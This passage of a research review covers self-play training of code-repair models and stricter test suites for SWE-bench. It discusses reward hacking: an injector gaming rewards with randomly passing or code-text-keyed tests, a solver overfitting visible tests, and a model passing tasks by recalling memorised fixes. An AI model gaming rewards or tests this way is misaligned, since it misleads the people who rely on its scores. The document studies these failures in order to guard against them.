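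The solver and injector start from Qwen3-Coder-30B, and the usual teacher is Qwen3.6-35B. Starting from 101 issues, Liang and colleagues report the following after the last of the main training rounds:

| Training | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Self-play SWE-RL | 29.1% | 13.1% |
| Self-play SWE-RL with teacher demonstrations | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| Teacher demonstrations without self-play | 30.8% | 9.8% |
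| SWE-growth | 31.7% | 17.2% |
| The teacher itself | 38.5% | 42.1% |

Terminal-Bench consists of tasks in a command-line terminal, and none of the methods trained on it. SWE-growth's result on Terminal-Bench is stronger evidence for the method than its result on SWE-bench Pro, because imitating the teacher without self-play did nearly as well on SWE-bench Pro but lowered the Terminal-Bench score. The imitation also used 6,805 issues, compared with 101 for SWE-growth.

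These gains need a replication before anyone relies on them. The scores vary by one to two points between evaluation runs, and three evaluations of one trained model don't show how much the result would change if the training were repeated. The first full round also made only 14 small updates to the solver, which is very little training for a gain of 1.7 points. A builder who can run the teacher could use it instead of the trained solver, since it is about the same size and scores much higher on both benchmarks.

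The case for self-play would be stronger if a weak teacher also worked. Liang and colleagues tried Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher, which solved slightly fewer issues than the untrained solver. On 688 shared issues, training raised the solver's total from 195 to 208. They point out that the trained solver solved 25 issues that neither original model had, but some of those could be luck, because rerunning a model usually gains a few issues and loses others.

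Rewarding the injector raised the share of its bugs that the solver fixed in all four attempts from 8.7% to 24.0%, and those bugs are useless for training. Among bugs that the solver fixed only sometimes, the teacher did better on all nine from the trained injector, compared with six of ten from the untrained one. Both results are weak evidence, because the percentages are consistent with samples of only 23 and 25 bugs.

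### Do injected bugs resemble real ones?

Tests can show that an edit broke something, but not that a programmer would ever make that edit. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained one model to break and repair single Python functions. The model kept getting better at repairing its own bugs, but its repair rate on realistic bugs rose early in training and later fell, most sharply on bugs that people had written or edited.

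The remedy was to reward the injector for edits similar to a set of 900 reference bugs and to mix those bugs into the solver's training. The average repair rate rose from 29.1% to 36.1%. Nearly all the gain was on bugs from language models and on model-written code that people had edited. On human-written bugs the rate rose from 63.7% to 65.0%, a gain of less than two of the 127 test problems. As few as 50 reference bugs helped. The reference bugs came from the same four sources as the test bugs, so a builder should collect references from the code the solver will work on.

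Wei and colleagues answer the realism objection by using real repositories, undoing real changes and reusing the solver's failed repairs. Their gains on real issues show that injected bugs don't have to look natural to be useful. But they trained for only 150 steps, and the drift Choi and colleagues saw appeared later in training.

Accidental bugs may be even better training data. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked an agent to add a feature without breaking anything and kept the cases where it broke a test. Training on these bugs gave a score two points higher than training on deliberate ones, with about half the data. The mix of bug types was also closer to that in real projects, but the patches were much longer. They averaged 4,376 tokens, compared with 435 for bugs an agent injected on purpose and 394 for real bugs in SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) instead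 trains a model on historical bug fixes to create similar bugs in other code.

### What a passing repair proves

The injector in Self-play SWE-RL selects existing tests and then removes or weakens some, so repairs are checked no more strictly than the project's own suite allows, and that suite may be weak. Without a test on [0, 0, 0], the repair that keeps two copies of each number would earn the full reward. The solver also sees the tests it has to pass, so it could write code that handles only those inputs. Wei and colleagues say they didn't observe this, but they suggest hiding some tests in future. Their benchmark gains are reassuring because the solver couldn't see the official tests.

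Over-specified tests probably do less harm. If a test requires the triplets in the original order, the solver can read the test and return them that way, but then part of what it learns is to copy an arbitrary detail of the old code.

An injector could also earn its reward without teaching the solver anything. Wei and colleagues describe a test that passes at random with probability $p$, whatever the solver does. At $p = 0.26$, the injector would earn a reward of about 0.37 per bug indefinitely. *Socratic-SWE* requires stable results across repeated runs, which would usually catch this. This requirement wouldn't catch a test that computes its verdict from the text of the submitted code, because the same code would always get the same result.

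Restricting the injector to existing tests doesn't fully solve the problem either. The injector could put the random failure in the code and scramble the whole project so that the solver can't find it. Or it could keep setting one narrow kind of task, such as multiplying longer and longer numbers. These strategies are theoretical, but because of them Wei and colleagues advise against running such self-play to its limit and recommend keeping the injector close to its original instructions and to varied, real code.

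## Adding adversarial tests to the suites that grade code

Wei and colleagues measured the gains from self-play by the number of SWE-bench issues solved. Each project's developers wrote the benchmark's official tests to check their own fix, so the tests sometimes accept other patches that are wrong. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django in which the developers' test checks the output of `escape()` but never runs `urlize()`, which needs a matching change. A patch that fixes `escape()` but not `urlize()` will pass.

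An attacker can strengthen such a suite by writing more tests that the wrong patches fail. HardTests and CodeHacker do this for contest problems, where a precise statement and an official solution settle most questions about correct behavior. A GitHub issue is usually vaguer. Two correct patches may differ in behavior that the issue doesn't specify, and the new tests have to accept both. A bad test also does more damage here than in a repair loop, because it applies to every system graded with the suite.

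### PatchDiff: looking for differences from the developers' fix

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, March 2025) examined 877 patches that three repair tools had written and SWE-bench Verified had accepted. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix, so the researchers began by running the rest of each project's existing tests, which requires no adversarial agent. This showed that 68 of the patches (7.8%) were wrong.

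They then built PatchDiff, which looks for tests that separate an accepted patch from the reference patch, meaning the developers' own fix:

1. PatchDiff runs the project's tests and records how they reach the changed code. It picks up to ten functions that the tests call directly, preferring those closest to the change.
2. For each function, GPT-4o-mini sees both patches, the surrounding code and an example of how a developer's test reaches the change. It writes ten test files that should pass with one patch and fail with the other.
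3. If a test file doesn't separate the patches and some of its tests fail with both, the model gets two chances to repair it so that it passes with the reference patch.
4. PatchDiff runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch. It keeps the test if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

One issue in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, was that creating the point (1, 2) with automatic evaluation switched off raised an error about imaginary coordinates. The accepted patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. PatchDiff's test tried to create a point with an imaginary coordinate, which the reference patch rejects but the accepted patch allows.

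PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the accepted patches (29.6%), and the full set of developer tests had missed 215 of those. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches, judged 22 wrong and four correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

A typical undecided case involved Matplotlib, a plotting library. The issue was about Python failing to save a certain kind of figure to a file, and it didn't specify whether the figure should still be linked to the drawing surface after loading. The link is lost with the accepted patch but still works with the reference patch. In two of the four correct cases, the reference patch had changed something unrelated to the issue, and in the other two the test used an input for which the behaviour was undefined.

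From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of the accepted patches were wrong, which added 6.4 points to the tools' average score (the abstract gives 6.2). This estimate counts every undecided case as acceptable, and counting them all as wrong would raise it to about 31%. Inspecting more patches wouldn't narrow that range much, because most of it comes from vague issues.

### SWE-ABS: building wrong patches to find weak tests

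A year later, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a stricter version of the whole benchmark in *SWE-ABS*. Their attacker, GPT-5, is given the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests, and works in two stages.

In the first stage, GPT-5 writes new tests, then reviews them and loosens any that require details specific to the reference patch, such as an exact error message. The system then uses program slicing to find the code that the patch depends on or could affect. Slicing starts from the changed lines and traces variables back to the lines that set the values the patch uses and forward to the lines that use the values it sets. It also follows the conditions that decide whether a line runs.

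For a three-sum patch that makes `lo` skip equal numbers, the slice would include the line that initializes `lo` and the line that later uses it to calculate the total. A coverage tool reports which lines in the slice no test has run, and GPT-5 writes tests that reach them. The slice stays inside the function or class that the patch changed, so in the Django example it would stop before `urlize()`.

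A test can run a line without checking its result, so in the second stage GPT-5 writes up to two mutants for each task, which are wrong patches that still pass the developers' tests. For example, one task was to make the astronomy library Astropy ignore capitalization when reading a file format that uses "NO" to mark missing data. The mutant accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No", which the developers' tests didn't include.

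Three model votes decide whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves the same as the reference patch. On a sample of 100 mutants, the votes matched human judgement on equivalence 98% of the time. If a mutant behaves differently but passes the tests, GPT-5 writes a test that the mutant fails and the reference patch passes. If a mutant behaves the same but fails, GPT-5 loosens the test that the mutant failed.

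That last rule should protect correct alternatives, but there are very few for it to protect. The prompt asks for wrong patches and forbids rewriting the reference patch in another form, so a correct alternative appears only when the model fails to follow the prompt. In the paper's example of an equivalent mutant, the only difference from the reference patch is a missing comment, which no ordinary test could detect.

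The voting step also compares each mutant with the reference patch. A correct mutant can therefore count as wrong if it differs from the reference in behavior the issue doesn't specify, and GPT-5 will then write a test to reject it. The voting prompt guards against one version of this mistake by treating a changed parameter value as irrelevant if the issue doesn't specify the original value.

### What the stricter tests changed

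Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 highest-scoring systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. UTBoost, in the first row, is an earlier system that also adds generated tests. The rank correlation compares the order of the systems before and after adding tests, and a value of 1 means the order didn't change.

| Added tests | Tasks with a newly rejected patch, out of 500 | Patches rejected, out of 11,041 | Average drop in score, in points | Rank correlation |
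|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 | 105 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| SWE-ABS, leaving out 53 tasks | 206 | 1,683 | 11.22 | 0.86 |
| SWE-ABS | 251 | 2,184 | 14.56 | 0.82 |

Most of the effect came from GPT-5's first set of tests, which lowered the average score by 10.3 points. Adding slicing brought the drop to 11.3 points, and adding the mutants brought it to 14.6. The whole process cost about $2.50 per task, so a benchmark's maintainers could afford to repeat it.

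The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place, and the second system moved up to first with 65.4%. All 30 systems changed rank, but they had started within 8.4 points of one another, so small differences in how much each score fell could reorder them. UTBoost changed the ranks of 24 of them while lowering the average score by less than a point.

The paper's appendix has better evidence on whether the rankings hold up, from 29 models that work only through a command line and originally scored between 8% and 74%. The new tests lowered the score of each of the top 14 models by 15 to 19 points, but no model moved more than three places. By the same formula, the rank correlation is about 0.99. The stricter tests therefore matter for choosing between two systems with similar scores, but hardly matter for telling a strong model from a weak one.

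### The 53 tasks with over-specified tests

Before reporting these results, Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks. They revised or removed tests in 53 tasks because those tests enforced details of the reference patch.

One of the 53 concerned pytest, a testing tool that crashed when displaying binary data under a strict Python setting. The developers' fix also cut the displayed text to 42 characters, a limit that does not appear in the issue. The new tests required the text to be no longer than 42 characters, so a patch that fixed the crash but kept the usual limit of 240 could fail.

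GPT-5 had already reviewed its own tests for this kind of mistake. In the paper's example of a successful review, the original test required an exact error message, and the loosened one still requires the message to contain "expected", "found" and "first column". A patch that explained the same error in different words would still fail.

The paper calls 53 out of 500 tasks a false-negative rate of 10.6%, where a false negative is a valid patch that the tests reject. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that the figure counts tasks with a bad test and doesn't measure the share of correct patches rejected. One bad test might reject dozens of submissions or none.

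Subtracting the second row of the table above from the third shows that the 53 tasks still account for 501 of the 2,184 rejections, or 23%, after the revision. The revised tests reject at least one patch in 45 of the 53 tasks (85%), compared with 206 of the other 447 (46%). These issues may be harder to solve properly, but the revision may also have left some over-specified checks behind. A cautious reader could use the smaller figure of 1,683 rejections, which excludes the 53 tasks.

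### Why a rejected patch isn't always a wrong patch

The SWE-ABS abstract treats all the rejected patches as incorrect. Two of the researchers examined a sample of 100 to learn what was wrong. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. Another 14 had mismatched types, boundary errors or off-by-one errors, and four had other errors.

None of these categories covers correct patches, so the sample describes the errors but can't show how often the tests were wrong. In the PatchDiff study, Wang and colleagues included "correct" and "uncertain" as possible answers, and they chose "uncertain" for two thirds of their sample.

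The paper's opening example shows why those answers matter. To fix a Django issue, patches had to pass the database password to a PostgreSQL program through an environment variable, which has to be a string. The reference patch converts the password to a string first, but 25 accepted patches don't. The new test supplies a whole number as the password, and all 25 fail. They are wrong if Django is supposed to accept numbers as passwords, but the issue, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention passwords given as numbers.

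As with EvolveCoder's extra tests, the 2,184 rejections show that the new suite is stricter, but not that the strictness is justified. Wu and colleagues, who audited the evidence in 33 studies and reports in November 2026, note that adding tests can never raise the number of patches accepted when the set of patches is fixed and each must pass every test.

Their audit also includes SWEPatchTest, a study that tried to measure both errors at once by checking generated tests against large pools of patches for 619 tasks. In the best configuration, the tests failed on the old code and passed on the reference patch for 59% of the tasks. They also accepted every patch labelled correct and rejected every patch labelled wrong for only 9% of the tasks. The labels come from the benchmarks' official tests, so some of the disagreements may be due to errors in the official tests.

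An older study of Java patches suggests that this does happen. Generated tests flagged 16 of 257 patches that people had labelled correct. A review found that ten of the 16 were wrong and six were false alarms, so relying on either the labels or the tests alone would have produced several errors.

### Developers' tests are also too strict

OpenAI has audited the human-written tests in two versions of SWE-bench. It created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having each of 1,699 problems reviewed by three engineers and keeping 500. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many of those 500 were still faulty.

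The audit covered 138 problems that o3, an OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details of one implementation. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other faults.

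For example, the tests for one problem in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses another name crashes before any test runs. In a SymPy problem, the description covers only one of three issues that the developers fixed at once, but the tests check all three.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model kept failing. But it amounts to 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark even if the 362 problems OpenAI didn't choose have no faults.

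Tests like these also reward a model for remembering the developers' fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from around Django 4.1.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Researchers working with investigator agents judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. Only the flagged tasks got the closer review, so some of the others may be broken too.

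The tests are too strict for some of these tasks and too weak for others. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark. However, SWE-ABS rejected at least one accepted patch in 97 (65%) of the 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks it tried.

The figures measure different things. SWE-ABS counts a task if a single patch fails, and it drew its sample from tasks that at least one system had passed. An engineer also might not call a task broken just because its tests miss an unusual mistake. Still, the gap is large enough that some of the new tests could be rejecting correct patches.

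### A procedure for admitting a new test

A new test should enter a grading suite only if the specification supports it and several independent correct solutions pass it. The maintainers could check this as follows:

1. Quote the specification for every check in the test. If no line supports a check, remove it. If the maintainers decide that the behaviour is required after all, they can add it to the task description, but then they have changed the task and should grade every system again.
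2. Collect at least five correct solutions that work in different ways. They should come from several people or models, and someone should judge them against the specification. Passing the old tests isn't enough, since those tests may be weak. Rewritten copies of the reference patch don't count as separate solutions.
3. Run the test on all of these solutions. If one fails, find the cause. Either the solution is wrong after all, or the test needs loosening.
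4. Confirm that the test rejects at least one wrong patch, and write down which requirement that patch breaks. Otherwise the test adds nothing to the suite.
5. Repeat the runs in a clean environment and check that the grading script reads the results correctly. Wu and colleagues report that when UTBoost's creators repaired the program that reads test logs, 79 patch results on SWE-bench Verified changed.
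6. Run the test on past submissions and read a sample of the patches it newly rejects. Label each one wrong, correct or uncertain. A correct patch sends the test back to step 3. If most cases are uncertain, leave the test out of the official score and report its results separately.

The number of solutions in step 2 determines how many bad tests get through. If an over-specified test rejects a share $s$ of all correct solutions, it passes $n$ independent ones with probability

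$$(1-s)^n.$$

A test that rejects 30% of correct solutions has a 17% chance of accepting all five in a sample of five, and a 3% chance of accepting all ten in a sample of ten. A test that rejects only 5% has a 60% chance of accepting all ten, so the procedure will miss many tests that reject a small share of correct solutions. Solutions from the same model tend to share details, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent solutions. The quotation in step 1 is therefore needed even when every solution passes.

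The pytest check on 42 characters fails the first step because the issue gives no limit. If a reviewer missed that, step 3 would reveal the problem, since a correct solution with the usual limit of 240 would fail the check. For the Django password test, someone would have to ask the maintainers whether a password may be a number. If they say yes, the description should say so and the test can be added to the suite. Until then, the 25 patches should keep their passing grade.
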